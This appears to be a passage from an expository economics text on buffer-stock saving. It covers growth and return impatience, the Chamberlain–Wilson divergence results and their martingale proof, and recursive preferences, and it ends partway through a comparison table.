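For an economy as a whole, total wealth matters more than the average of individual ratios. Harmenberg's paper explains the difference with an example. All households start with the same permanent income, then half gain 50 percent and half lose 50 percent, so the lucky half ends up with 75 percent of all permanent income.

The savers with 52 each now have permanent incomes of 154.5 or 51.5, so the simple average of their ratios is 0.673. The average weighted by permanent income is 0.75 × 0.337 + 0.25 × 1.01 = 0.505, the same as if there had been no shocks, because it equals total wealth divided by total income. When a household's income halves, its ratio doubles but its weight in the average halves. These two effects cancel, so E[1/ψ] drops out of the condition for the pseudo-target.

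Harmenberg turns this into a general method. To follow the income-weighted distribution, he multiplies the probability of each permanent shock by the size of the shock, so that a shock of 1.5 with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. With these weights, Szeidl's proof carries over unchanged and gives a looser condition:

log(Þ/G) < E[ψ log ψ].

The right side is never negative, so the inequality holds whenever growth impatience does. In the last row of the table, individual ratios have no stable distribution, but the income-weighted distribution is stable.

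Harmenberg uses this to prove Carroll's conjecture that total consumption grows at the same rate as total permanent income in the long run. Total wealth then grows at that rate too. Getting from a stable distribution to steady growth also requires a finite weighted average, which requires Þ to be below G. The looser condition alone would allow Þ to exceed G slightly, by up to 0.5 percent at σ = 0.1. In that case the wealth of very rich savers, and therefore total wealth, would grow faster than total income.

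The average of individual ratios can behave very differently from the ratio of totals. Carroll and Shanker simulate 4 million savers for 2,000 periods in an economy with growth impatience where Szeidl's condition fails. Over the last 1,000 periods, the average ratio of spending to permanent income keeps growing at what looks like a constant rate, although total spending stays in proportion to total income. Many of these savers have ordinary amounts of wealth but very low incomes, so the growing average doesn't mean that they are saving without limit.

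### When savers can die

If people in these populations live forever, their permanent shocks also accumulate, so permanent income becomes more and more unequal and never reaches a stable distribution. Most models of this type therefore give each person a constant chance of dying each year and replace the dead with newcomers. If that chance is high enough relative to the size of the shocks, the spread of permanent income stays finite.

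The effect of death on total wealth depends on who receives the estates. In Olivier Blanchard's 1985 arrangement, survivors receive the wealth of the dead in proportion to their own wealth. If L is the chance of surviving a year, this raises the return on wealth to R/L. Because savers may not live to see the future, their discount factor also falls to βL. The two changes cancel in Þ, and the condition for total wealth to keep pace with total income is still that Þ is below G.

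Carroll and Shanker also consider the opposite extreme, in which a 100 percent tax takes every estate and the proceeds vanish from the economy. The condition then becomes

L × Þ/G < 1,

where Þ uses a discount factor that already allows for the risk of death. Suppose L is 0.975, which gives an average remaining life of about 40 years, and income does not grow. If Þ is 1.015, the wealth of each very rich saver grows by 1.5 percent a year for as long as they live. But 2.5 percent of them die each year and their fortunes disappear, so the total held by such savers shrinks by about 1 percent a year. Total wealth stays bounded even though no individual's wealth would if they lived forever.

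This is a weak reason to expect limits on wealth in practice, because people's estates do not vanish when they die. Carroll and Shanker cite evidence that most households' bequests come to less than 2 percent of lifetime earnings, so assuming that estates vanish may make models of typical people only slightly less accurate. But the fortunes that matter for unbounded accumulation are very large, and these usually go to heirs, who can keep saving.

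### Patient savers with a finite target

Growth impatience can hold even when βR is above 1. Raising β to 0.99 in the main calibration makes βR 1.030 and Þ 1.015. Without risk, this saver would want spending to rise by 1.5 percent a year, which makes them absolutely patient. But their income grows by 3 percent a year, so Þ/G is 0.985. Allowing for permanent shocks raises this to 0.995, which is still below 1, so the saver has strong growth impatience and a finite target ratio.

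The reason is the same as for the saver at the start of this section. Someone whose income is about to rise by 3 percent will be better off next year without saving anything. At β = 0.99, a saved unit is worth 1.0296/1.0609, or about 0.97, of a unit spent now. The saver is willing to wait for higher spending, but their income already rises faster than they want their spending to. Wealth has no upper limit, since it grows with income.

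With these values of R, G, γ and σ, strong growth impatience holds for every β below about 0.9999. Growth impatience fails only if β is above 1.02, which would mean caring more about next year than about this one. Lowering the curvature γ from 2 to 1.1 makes the saver with β = 0.99 much more willing to shift spending over time and raises Þ to 1.027. Growth impatience then holds only narrowly, and both strong growth impatience and Szeidl's condition fail.

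Now suppose β is back at 0.96 and γ at 2, but permanent income does not grow on average. Þ is 0.999 and G is 1, so the saver has both absolute impatience and growth impatience. Strong growth impatience fails, with a factor of 1.009, and would require β to be below about 0.94. Szeidl's condition also fails, because log(Þ/G) is −0.0008 and E[log ψ] is −0.005. In the previous section, βR below 1 was enough to bound the wealth of a saver with these preferences when income fluctuated between fixed levels. Here it does not ensure that the ratio has a stable distribution. A typical saver's permanent income falls by 0.5 percent a year, even though the average across savers is constant, while a rich saver runs down wealth by only 0.08 percent a year.

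A very patient saver therefore has a finite target only if income keeps growing indefinitely. Few people can count on that, since earnings usually level off in middle age and fall at retirement. If growth stopped for good, the saver with β = 0.99 would no longer be growth impatient, because Þ would still be 1.015 and G would be 1. A rich saver's wealth would then grow by about 1.5 percent a year and keep rising relative to income.

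## Patience that exactly offsets the return: the Schechtman and Chamberlain–Wilson results

When R = 1.04 and income fluctuates between fixed limits, a saver with β = 0.96 eventually stops accumulating because βR is just below 1, while a saver with β = 0.99 never stops. βR is exactly 1 when β is about 0.9615. Without risk, a saver with this β would keep spending constant.

It would be a coincidence for one household's patience to exactly offset the return. Economists study this case because, as Violante notes, the return settles at this level in an economy with identical households and no risk or growth. In this case, with enough income risk, the saver's wealth goes to infinity. The first economists to study the problem reached a milder result because savings in their models earned no interest.

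### When savings earn no interest

The work began as an attempt to formalize Milton Friedman's 1957 permanent income hypothesis, which holds that people base their spending on their long-run average income rather than on what they earn in a particular year. Yaari (1976), in *A law of large numbers in the theory of consumer's choice under uncertainty*, considers a saver who values all years equally and earns no interest on savings, so that β and R are both 1. Utility summed over an endless life could then be infinite, so Yaari has the saver plan for a life of T years and lets T grow.

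Income is independent from year to year, and the saver only has to be solvent over life as a whole. By the law of large numbers, spending in every year converges to average income with probability 1 as the length of life, T, goes to infinity. If a coin toss sets income at 50 or 150 each year, average income over 10,000 years has a standard deviation of 0.5. The saver therefore knows almost exactly how much they will earn in total, and they do best by spreading it evenly because marginal utility falls as spending rises.

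Schechtman's *An income fluctuation problem* (1976) rules out borrowing. Spending still converges to average income, but only as the saver's age and planned length of life both go to infinity, and savings go to infinity too. The coin-toss income shows why savings have to grow. If the saver spent exactly 100 a year, savings would follow a random walk with no drift, which eventually falls below any floor. Spending 99 instead adds 1 a year to savings on average. The chance of ever running out is then about 14 percent for a saver who starts with 2,500 and about 0.03 percent for one who starts with 10,000. As savings grow, the saver can safely spend closer to 100, so spending approaches the average from below while savings keep growing.

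Bewley (1977), in *The permanent income hypothesis*, keeps the ban on borrowing and extends the result. Income need not be independent from year to year, and the utility function can vary at random, as long as the probabilities governing both stay the same over time. Bewley also allows some discounting. As the horizon and the saver's age go to infinity and β approaches 1, marginal utility converges to a constant, so the saver is fully protected from income risk in the limit.

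In these models, where savings earn no interest, even a huge stock of savings does not raise long-run spending. Someone with 10,000 who spends an extra 1 a year runs out in 10,000 years. At R = 1.04 the same 10,000 earns 400 a year forever, so if a saver's wealth goes to infinity, their spending cannot stay near average income.

### Three results for a constant return

Chamberlain and Wilson circulated a working paper on the case with interest and discounting in 1984 and published it in 2000. Sotomayor's *On income fluctuations and capital gains* (1984) had examined this case for income that is independent from year to year. Chamberlain and Wilson let income follow almost any random process, including one whose probabilities change over time. Their saver lives forever and has a β below 1. They also allow a random return, but the main results below are for constant R.

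- If βR is above 1, spending goes to infinity with probability 1, provided the saver has a positive income in at least one period.
- If βR is 1 and income is certain, spending converges to the highest level that future income can sustain.
- If βR is 1 and the discounted value of future income always remains uncertain enough, spending goes to infinity with probability 1.

The borrowing limit can take nearly any form, because Chamberlain and Wilson turn every limit into a ban on borrowing by redefining income. Suppose someone earns between 50 and 150 a year and may owe up to 250 at R = 1.04. Staying at the limit costs 10 a year in interest. This person faces the same problem as someone who cannot borrow, earns between 40 and 140, and starts with an extra 250. A looser limit therefore does not prevent divergence, though Chamberlain and Wilson show that it never increases the wealth a saver holds,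 at any date and after any history of income.

The sustainable level in the second result needs a definition. For each year t, take only the income from that year onwards and work out the constant amount it could pay for ever:

S_t = ((R − 1)/R) × (y_t + y_{t+1}/R + y_{t+2}/R² + …).

Spending converges to the largest S_t, or to their upper limit if none is largest. Suppose income alternates between 50 and 150, starting with 50. S_t is about 99 counting from a poor year and about 101 counting from a good year. A saver who could borrow would spend about 99 every year. A saver who cannot borrow has only 50 in the first year, so they spend 50 then and about 101 in every later year. The borrowing ban therefore lowers spending by about 49 in the first year and raises it by about 2 in every later year. Chamberlain and Wilson prove more generally that when income is certain, a tighter borrowing limit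 never lowers long-run spending, provided that the discounted value of what the saver can spend stays the same.

### How uncertain income has to be

Some income risk is not enough for the third result. Chamberlain and Wilson require that, whatever has happened so far, the saver can never be nearly sure of the discounted value of their future income. In symbols, there must be some ε above 0 such that

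P(b ≤ y_t + y_{t+1}/R + y_{t+2}/R² + … ≤ b + ε) < 1 − ε

for every number b and every year t, where the probability takes account of everything the saver knows in year t. No range of width ε, wherever it lies, can contain the discounted value with a probability of 1 − ε or more.

If income has an upper limit, it is enough for the variance of discounted future income to stay above some fixed positive number in all circumstances. When a coin toss sets income at 50 or 150 each year and R is 1.04, this variance is 2,500/(1.04² − 1), or about 30,600 (a standard deviation of 175). It is the same every year, so the condition holds.

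The condition fails for someone who has a risky salary for 40 years and then a fixed pension. Their income is certain after retirement, so their spending settles at a finite level. It also fails if a worker might at any time get a permanent post with a guaranteed salary, because it has to hold after every possible history, including those in which the worker gets the post. Income can even stay random forever without satisfying the condition. Suppose a coin toss every other year decides whether the saver gets a bonus of 50 at once or 52 a year later. At R = 1.04 the two are worth the same, so the toss affects the timing of income but not its discounted value, and a saver with a little wealth can offset this risk completely.

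### The proof

The proof follows the marginal value of wealth. Let V(m) be the highest lifetime utility the saver can expect with resources of m, so that V′(m) is the value of one more unit. The saver can always keep that unit, which becomes R units next year, so V′(m) is at least βR E[V′(m′)]. When βR is 1, this means

V′(m) ≥ E[V′(m′)].

As in the Euler equation, the two sides are equal unless the saver has hit the borrowing limit.

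Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value next period is never above its current value. Lyons (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Martingales*, gives the example of a gambler's fortune, which is a martingale if the games are fair and a supermartingale if they are unfavourable. The marginal value of wealth is also a supermartingale, but it falls when the saver gets richer. It is never negative, because extra wealth does no harm. Maffezzoli (2015) derives the same property from the Euler equation, with marginal utility in place of V′.

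Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that cannot go below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Chamberlain and Wilson describe this as the random counterpart of the rule that a bounded sequence moving in only one direction has a limit. Zhou (2023) gives a proof that counts how often the quantity rises from one level to a higher one. A gambler who starts betting on the quantity whenever it is below 1 and stops when it passes 2 earns at least 1 from each completed rise. An unfinished bet can lose at most 1, since the quantity cannot go below zero. No betting system makes an average profit from an unfavourable game, so the average number of completed rises is at most 1, however long the game lasts. The same reasoning gives a finite bound on the average for any other pair of levels. A quantity that never settled down would have to rise infinitely often between some pair of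 levels, so this has probability 0.

When βR is above 1, the supermartingale (βR)^t × V′(m_t) has a finite limit. Since (βR)^t goes to infinity, V′(m_t) must go to zero. With β = 0.99 and R = 1.04, for example, (βR)^t is about 18 after a century and 342 after two. Marginal utility is never above V′, because the saver could always spend an extra unit of wealth. It therefore goes to zero as well, which requires spending to go to infinity. The argument doesn't depend on the saver's income, except that the saver must have some to start with.

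When βR is 1, the factor (βR)^t stays at 1, so the convergence of V′ does not by itself show that its limit is zero. Without risk, the limit is generally positive. Chamberlain and Wilson therefore assume that V′ converges to a positive number with positive probability, and derive a contradiction.

Spending would then settle too. Suppose the spending of a saver with the coin-toss income settles at just over 100, so that from some year on it is almost certain to stay between 100 and 101. At R = 1.04, the present value of all later spending is between 2,500 and 2,525. The saver's savings plus the present value of their future income must match this. A surplus of 10 would grow to about 505 after a century and over 25,000 after two. Wealth would go to infinity while spending stayed near 100, which cannot be the best plan, since anyone that rich would do better to spend more. A deficit would grow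 just as fast and break the borrowing limit.

The present value of future income must therefore fall within a range 25 wide, which the saver can calculate in advance from their savings. With a standard deviation of 175, the chance of this is at most about 6 percent. If spending stays between 100 and 100.1, the range is 2.5 wide and the chance is about 0.6 percent. But if spending converged, then for any band, however narrow, the saver would in some circumstances be almost certain to stay within it for ever. The uncertainty condition rules this out. V′ therefore cannot converge to a positive number, so it goes to zero and spending goes to infinity.

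Angeletos gives a shorter argument that wealth has no upper limit when income is independent from year to year. Suppose resources could never exceed some level. A saver at that level would stay there after the best income and fall below it after any other. Because V′ is higher when resources are lower, the average V′ next year would exceed V′ this year, which contradicts the inequality. This argument leaves open a stable distribution with no upper limit, in which wealth passes every level but keeps falling back. The convergence theorem rules out such a distribution, because V′ would rise and fall forever instead of converging.

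Schechtman and Bewley also used the convergence theorem, but they needed the law of large numbers, or a version of it for dependent incomes, to identify the limit. Their models therefore require the probabilities governing income to stay the same over time, while Chamberlain and Wilson's proof does not.

### What the assumptions contribute

Chamberlain and Wilson assume that utility lies between 0 and some maximum M, however much the saver spends. Lifetime utility is then at most M/(1 − β). The value of wealth is concave, so the last unit is never worth more than the average unit, and therefore

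V′(m) ≤ M/((1 − β)m).

As resources go to infinity, V′ goes to zero and spending has to go to infinity. The proof relies on this to rule out a very rich saver who keeps spending only 100.

Utility with constant relative risk aversion never meets this assumption. When γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and when γ is above 1, it falls to minus infinity as spending approaches zero. Logarithmic utility has both problems. For γ above 1, the problem is easy to fix if income is independent from year to year and never falls below some positive amount. With the coin-toss income and βR equal to 1, a saver never spends less than 50, because someone with only 50 cannot be worse off next year and so has no reason to save. We can therefore replace utility below 50 with a function that stays finite at zero without changing the saver's decisions, so the result covers a saver with γ = 2. For γ of 1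 or less, Sotomayor's treatment is more useful because it allows unbounded utility when income is independent.

Utility must also keep rising with spending. Suppose instead that it peaks when spending is 200. V′ still goes to zero, but marginal utility is now zero at 200, so spending converges to 200. Once the saver has 3,750, the interest of 150 and the lowest possible income of 50 always cover that spending. Chamberlain and Wilson call such a limit bliss, and it is infinite for a saver who always wants more.

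The infinite life matters most, because wealth cannot diverge in a finite one. Even long before a finite life ends, income risk need not make wealth rise.

### Why risk aversion does not explain the result

Under the theorem, spending eventually exceeds every level and stays above it, with probability 1. Chamberlain and Wilson call it "a bit misleading" to explain this by saying that people who dislike risk save more when their income is uncertain, and that this extra saving accumulates for ever. That explanation shows at most that savings will be larger on average. Risk aversion does matter, because the result can fail without it. If utility is linear over a wide enough range and βR is 1, the saver does not care when they spend, and can optimally spend all their income every year.

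Over a finite horizon, the explanation can be wrong even about average spending. In Chamberlain and Wilson's counterexample, each year's income is last year's multiplied by a random factor with a mean of 1, and a risk-averse saver has quadratic utility over the whole range that spending can reach. Suppose income starts at 100 and each year rises or falls by 10 percent with equal probability. Expected income in every later year then equals current income. Quadratic utility makes marginal utility linear, so the Euler equation requires expected spending to stay constant. The saver can meet this condition by spending exactly what they earn. They would still save nothing if the annual changes were 20 percent instead of 10. In both cases, expected spending stays at 100 in every future year rather than rising.

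This is consistent with the theorem because the saver has a last year. If the same income process went on forever, it would fail the uncertainty condition. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves income 1 percent lower, so in the long run income shrinks towards zero for almost everyone, even though the average across savers stays at 100. Once someone's income is tiny, the risk to it is also tiny, and they can be nearly sure that the discounted value of their future income is close to zero.

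Violante shows that a quadratic saver's wealth follows a random walk without drift when income is independent and there is no borrowing limit, so wealth does not go to infinity. Expected marginal utility also stays constant in this case, but quadratic marginal utility becomes negative once spending passes the point where utility peaks, and it has no lower bound. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply.

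Chamberlain and Wilson write that any intuitive explanation they could devise "ultimately appeals in an essential way to the martingale convergence theorems". The nearest everyday comparison is probably a gambler who keeps playing fair games with a stake that never falls below some fixed amount. The gambler eventually goes broke, because the betting stops only when their fortune reaches zero. Similarly, income shocks keep moving the marginal value of wealth as long as it is positive, so it can settle only at zero, where the saver is so rich that their income no longer matters.

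### How often savings run out

By the same reasoning, Chamberlain and Wilson prove that when βR is 1, income is uncertain enough and its marginal utility has an upper limit, there is a positive probability that the borrowing limit binds at least once, even though savings eventually grow without bound. Marginal utility goes to zero and has an upper limit, so its expected value must also go to zero. If the borrowing limit never did bind, expected marginal utility would instead stay at its starting value forever.

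A saver with γ = 2 and the coin-toss income who now spends 200 a year needs savings of about 2,500. Marginal utility starts at 1/200², and until the savings run out, its expected value next year equals its value this year. If the savings never run out, marginal utility goes to zero. If they do, the saver is then spending between 50 and about 67, because anyone with more than 67 would keep something back in case next year's income is only 50. So marginal utility when savings run out is between 1/67² and 1/50². For the average outcome to equal the starting value, the chance of ever running out must lie between (50/200)² and (67/200)², or roughly 6 and 11 percent. For someone who now spends 1,000 a year, the chance is between 0.25 and 0.45 percent.

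If income has an upper limit, the borrowing limit binds only a finite number of times. A saver who runs out of wealth can spend only their income the next year, so they cannot keep running out if spending goes to infinity.

If income can instead be zero and marginal utility is infinite at zero spending, the saver always saves something, so the borrowing limit never binds. Across a large group of such savers, average marginal utility stays constant over time, although each saver's marginal utility goes to zero with probability 1. The average does not fall because a shrinking minority has less and less to spend, which raises their marginal utility, while everyone else becomes rich.

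### Growing income and a finite ratio

The theorems are consistent with the results on growth impatience, because Chamberlain and Wilson's results are about the level of spending, which can grow without limit along with income. The saver with β = 0.99 and income growth of 3 percent has a βR of about 1.03, so their spending goes to infinity, yet in Carroll and Shanker's model they have a finite target ratio.

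Spending can go to infinity even when the saver has no savings. If βR is 1 and income is certain to grow by 3 percent a year, a saver who cannot borrow ends up spending exactly what they earn, so their spending grows without limit. Chamberlain and Wilson's result for certain income implies this, because the level of spending that future income could sustain has no upper limit.

If income has passing shocks but no permanent ones, the condition for the ratio is the condition for the level in different units. Once everything is divided by permanent income, the return factor is R/G. With constant relative risk aversion, the division also takes a factor of G^(1−γ) a year out of utility, so the discount factor becomes βG^(1−γ). The saver now faces a problem with no income growth, in which the product of the discount factor and the return factor is

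βG^(1−γ) × R/G = βR/G^γ = (Þ/G)^γ.

This is below 1 exactly when Þ is below G, the growth impatience condition. Suppose again that βR is 1, G is 1.03 and γ is 2. In the new units the return factor is about 1.010 and the discount factor is 0.934, so their product is 0.943. If the transitory shocks are bounded and independent from year to year, Schechtman and Escudero's theorem then puts a ceiling on the ratio. The table compares four savers who cannot borrow, all with R = 1.04, βR = 1 and γ = 2. In the risky cases, income is half or one and a half times its trend with equal probability.

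| Income | Spending in the long run | Ratio of wealth to trend income |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, no growth | Stays constant | Stays constant |
| Risky, no growth | Goes to infinity | Goes to infinity |
| Certain, growing by 3 percent | Goes to infinity | Falls to zero |
| Risky, growing by 3 percent | Goes to infinity | Stays below a ceiling |

Permanent shocks complicate this comparison because dividing by permanent income makes the return on the ratio random. They also prevent Chamberlain and Wilson's result for βR = 1 from applying, because a long enough run of bad shocks can leave permanent income so low that hardly any risk remains in absolute terms, which violates the uncertainty condition. The result for βR > 1 does not need that condition. In Carroll and Shanker's model the saver never spends everything, so the Euler equation holds exactly and the same supermartingale argument applies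 to marginal utility. The spending of the saver with β = 0.99 therefore goes to infinity with or without permanent shocks, and would do so even if permanent income stopped growing on average.

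## Return impatience: when no best plan exists

A saver whose wealth grows without bound can still have a best plan. With β = 0.99, R = 1.04, γ = 2 and no income growth, a very rich saver spends about 2.4 percent of their wealth each year. The rest earns 4 percent, so wealth and spending both rise by about 1.5 percent a year forever. With γ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, no best plan exists, because the saver can always do better by waiting another year to start spending.

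Return impatience, the condition that Þ is below R, rules this out. It means desired spending grows more slowly than wealth left untouched. When the condition fails, there is usually no best spending rule from which to work out whether wealth grows without bound.

### The share of wealth spent each year

Suppose there is no risk, and count the present value of future income as part of the saver's total wealth. In the last year of life the saver spends everything. In any earlier year they spend a share k and keep 1 − k, which grows to R(1 − k) per unit of wealth. Next year they spend a share k′ of that. Spending therefore grows by a factor of k′R(1 − k)/k, and the Euler equation requires this factor to be Þ. Rearranging gives

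1/k = 1 + (Þ/R) × (1/k′).

Since k is 1 in the last year, 1/k is 1 + Þ/R one year earlier and 1 + Þ/R + (Þ/R)² two years earlier. With n more years to come after this one,

1/k = 1 + Þ/R + (Þ/R)² + … + (Þ/R)ⁿ.

If Þ is below R, the sum approaches 1/(1 − Þ/R) as life gets longer, so the share approaches 1 − Þ/R. If Þ equals R, the sum is n + 1, so a saver with 100 years left spends 1 percent of their wealth and one with 1,000 years left spends 0.1 percent. If Þ is above R, the share shrinks even faster. The table shows the share spent this year by two savers who both earn 4 percent.

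| Years left, including this one | γ = 2, β = 0.96 (Þ = 0.999) | γ = 0.5, β = 0.99 (Þ = 1.060) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.33% |
| 500 | 3.9% | 0.00014% |
| Limit | 3.9% | 0 |

With a million dollars and 500 years to live, the second saver would spend $1.36 this year.

### Why waiting always looks better

As life gets longer, the second saver's best plan approaches never spending anything, which is the worst plan available to someone who lives forever.

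To see why no other plan is best, suppose this saver has wealth but no income. Utility is 2√c when γ is 0.5. Starting any spending plan a year later makes each payment 4 percent larger, which raises its utility by 1.98 percent, while the extra year of discounting lowers it by 1 percent. The delay therefore raises lifetime utility by 0.96 percent, and each further year of delay does the same. In general, a year's delay multiplies lifetime utility by βR^(1−γ), which equals (Þ/R)^γ and is above 1 exactly when Þ is above R.

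This argument applies to plans with finite lifetime utility. Some plans have infinite utility, but that doesn't make any of them best. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2020), in *An elementary approach to the Merton problem*, consider an investor with no salary who spends a constant share of wealth. When γ is below 1 and return impatience fails, lifetime utility rises towards infinity as that share falls to a critical level. For the saver above, spending 2 percent of wealth a year instead of 4 percent multiplies lifetime utility by 14, and spending 1.9 percent multiplies it by more than 200. At about 1.89 percent or less, lifetime utility is infinite. Spending 1.5 percent, spending 1 percent, and throwing away half the money before spending 1 percent of the rest are then all equally good by this measure.

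Economists met a similar problem in the 1960s when they studied how much a society should save. Tjalling Koopmans considered a planner who gives equal weight to everyone, present and future, while the population keeps growing. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that such a planner gains by saving for a burst of consumption later, when more people will be alive to enjoy it. Since the population keeps growing while the planner waits, waiting longer is always better, so the burst never comes, and in the limit the society saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

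When the planner instead counts only the average utility at each date, Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, finds that zero is the smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists. In his model the return on capital falls as the society accumulates more of it. But if an individual saver's return stays at 4 percent however much they save, and γ is 0.5, even a discount rate of 1 percent is too low for an optimal plan to exist.

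### Which savers have no best plan

Raising both sides of Þ < R to the power γ and dividing by R turns return impatience into

β < R^(γ−1).

If R is at least 1 and γ is above 1, the right side is at least 1, so every saver with β below 1 satisfies the condition. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), Þ/R equals β, and the saver spends a share 1 − β of total wealth whatever the return. A saver with a positive return can be too patient only when γ is below 1. At R = 1.04 and γ = 0.5, β has to be below 0.981. At the same return with β = 0.99, the condition fails when γ is below about 0.74.

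Low curvature has this effect because it makes utility nearly linear. When βR is 1.0296, a saver who waits a year to spend a unit gains 2.96 percent in discounted utility if marginal utility is the same in both years. The saver therefore shifts spending into later years until marginal utility falls fast enough to cancel the gain. With γ = 2, spending has to grow by only 1.5 percent a year. With γ = 0.5, doubling spending reduces marginal utility by only 29 percent, so spending has to grow by 6 percent a year. With γ = 0.1, it would have to grow by 34 percent. Wealth that earns 4 percent cannot pay for spending that grows by 6 percent forever, however little the saver spends in the first year.

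Return impatience can also fail when γ is above 1 if savings lose value. Suppose γ is 2, β is 0.99 and savings shrink by 2 percent a year, so that R is 0.98. Utility is −1/c, and someone who lives off savings has to cut spending so quickly that each year lowers total utility by more than the year before, even after discounting. Herdegen and colleagues prove that every plan is then worth minus infinity. This saver also has no best plan, but the reason is that all plans are equally bad, not that waiting is always better.

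Whether a best plan exists also depends on how long the high return lasts. *Optimal Investment and Consumption in a Stochastic Factor Model* (2025) studies an investor whose opportunities switch at random between states. A state that would rule out a best plan if it were permanent may still allow one if it ends soon enough. For the saver with γ = 0.5, waiting a year gains 0.96 percent, so a 1 percent chance each year that the return drops permanently to 1 percent is just enough to restore a best plan. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the years before the drop are enough to make expected utility infinite.

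### Separating risk aversion from willingness to wait

Because γ governs both risk aversion and willingness to shift spending over time, a low γ describes someone who hardly minds gambles and will also wait a long time for a small gain. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, allow a saver to be cautious about risk but willing to wait. Let η be the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures willingness to shift spending and equals 1/γ in the standard case. The saver's lifetime value V then satisfies

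V^(1−1/η) = c^(1−1/η) + β × M^(1−1/η), with M = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

M is the certain value that the saver would accept in place of next year's uncertain V′. It depends on γ, while η determines how the saver trades off spending now against M.

Return impatience then becomes (βR)^η < R, as *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2026) explains. Risk aversion drops out because doubling every possible V′ also doubles M, whatever γ is. γ affects how the saver averages over good and bad outcomes but not how fast value can grow. A saver with γ = 10 is very averse to risk but still has no best plan if η = 2, β = 0.99 and R = 1.04. With γ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and the same β and R, the saver hardly minds risk, yet return impatience holds.

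Wang, Wang and Yang (2016), in *Optimal consumption and savings with stochastic income and recursive utility*, give the continuous-time version. A saver who can fully insure their income spends a share r + η(δ − r) of total wealth each year, where r is the interest rate and δ is the discount rate. With r at 4 percent, δ at 1 percent and η at 2, the share would be −2 percent, which is impossible. The share is positive only if δ is above (1 − 1/η)r. With r still at 4 percent, δ must exceed 2 percent for η = 2 and about 1.3 percent for η = 1.5. If η is 1 or less, any positive discount rate is enough.

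*Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (2022) describes considerable debate among economists about which values of η are realistic, and Wang and colleagues point out that estimates differ widely between people. They also note that a group of influential finance models needs both high risk aversion and η above 1 to match asset prices. If those models describe real investors, return impatience seriously restricts how patient those investors can be.

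Risk aversion still affects the size of the buffer. Wang and colleagues find that when income is uninsurable, raising γ from 3 to 6 increases long-run savings from about 6 to almost 18 times earnings. Risk aversion can also affect whether the model makes sense. *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) requires (1 − γ)/(1 − 1/η) to be positive so that the terms in its continuous-time utility equation have compatible signs. This rules out setting both γ and η above 1, as the finance models do.

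### A chance of zero income

Carroll and Shanker show that a saver with γ above 1 and a probability π of zero income each year can have a sensible spending rule under weaker conditions. Someone with almost no savings cares overwhelmingly about the zero-income case, because they would then have almost nothing to spend and marginal utility would be enormous. They therefore act as if no income were certain, but give next year a weight of πβ instead of β. Replacing β with πβ in the recursion multiplies Þ by π^(1/γ), so the share that the poorest savers spend approaches

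1 − π^(1/γ) × Þ/R.

In Carroll and Shanker's main calibration, the share spent ranges from 3.9 percent for the very rich to an upper limit of about 93 percent. Weak return impatience, the condition that π^(1/γ) × Þ/R is below 1, keeps the upper limit above zero.

This condition rarely matters in practice. Carroll and Shanker calculate that in an example with π = 0.1, γ = 2 and β = 0.96, it fails only if savings lose more than 90 percent of their value every year. If π is 1, so the saver never has income, the condition becomes ordinary return impatience.

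Their other condition is finite value of autarky. Autarky here means spending exactly one's permanent income each year. Permanent income changes by a factor of Gψ a year, so the expected discounted utility of this plan changes by a factor of βE[(Gψ)^(1−γ)]. The condition is

βG^(1−γ)E[ψ^(1−γ)] < 1.

When this condition holds, the utilities have a finite sum. Larger permanent shocks raise the left side of the condition when γ is above 1, because years of very low income weigh heavily. Carroll and Shanker prove that this condition and weak return impatience together are enough for the spending rule to converge as the saver's last period moves further away.

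### When income growth rescues a solution

Without permanent shocks, finite value of autarky is β < G^(γ−1), which is return impatience with G in place of R. It can also be written as

Þ < R^(1/γ) × G^(1−1/γ).

When γ is above 1, the right side is a weighted geometric average of R and G, so Þ can be below it only if Þ is below at least one of them. A saver who satisfies the condition must therefore have return impatience, growth impatience or both. Permanent shocks only make the condition stricter, so this conclusion still holds.

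It leaves one odd possibility, R ≤ Þ < G, in which return impatience fails but growth impatience holds. Suppose γ = 2, β = 0.99, savings shrink by 2 percent a year and income is certain to grow by 1 percent. Then Þ is 0.985, above R = 0.98 but below G = 1.01. Without the income, every plan would be worth minus infinity. With the income and unlimited borrowing, the saver could spend without limit, because income's growth rate exceeds the interest rate and its present value is therefore infinite.

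A ban on borrowing solves both problems. Once their savings run out, the saver spends exactly what they earn. Carroll and Shanker work backwards from that date. Spending grows by a factor of Þ a year and income by a factor of G, so the ratio of spending to income must be G/Þ times as high in each year as in the next. This method implies that someone with savings worth 8 years' income spends about 1.7 times their income, and someone with savings worth 100 years' income spends about 3.8 times theirs. As savers get richer, the share they spend of an extra unit approaches zero, but their spending always rises with wealth. When income is risky, the chance of earning nothing has the same effect as the ban.

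Carroll and Shanker's numerical example of this case is less convincing. They set γ to 2, R to 0.98, β to 1 and G to 0.99. The spending rule converges, but the finite value of autarky condition fails because β is above G. Under every plan, spending shrinks along with income in the long run, so lifetime utility is minus infinity. The rule is the limit of the best finite-horizon plans, but its lifetime utility is no higher than that of any other plan.

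*A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) shows in a more general model that if income is always zero, no solution exists when its counterpart of return impatience fails. When γ is below 1, income growth cannot restore finite utility. If return impatience then fails and G is above R, βG^(1−γ) is above 1, so even a consumer who just spends their income each year has infinite utility.

### Four savers

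The table compares four savers who earn a return of 4 percent and cannot borrow. Their income has bounded passing shocks but no permanent ones. The third column lists the conditions that hold when income grows by 1 percent a year (G = 1.01). The last two columns compare this case with one in which income does not grow.

| Saver | Þ | Impatience conditions that hold at G = 1.01 | Share of wealth spent when very rich | Outcome if income grows by 1% a year | Outcome if income does not grow |
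|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, β = 0.96 | 0.999 | Absolute, growth, return | 3.9% | Wealth grows with income; ratio stays finite | Level of wealth stays bounded |
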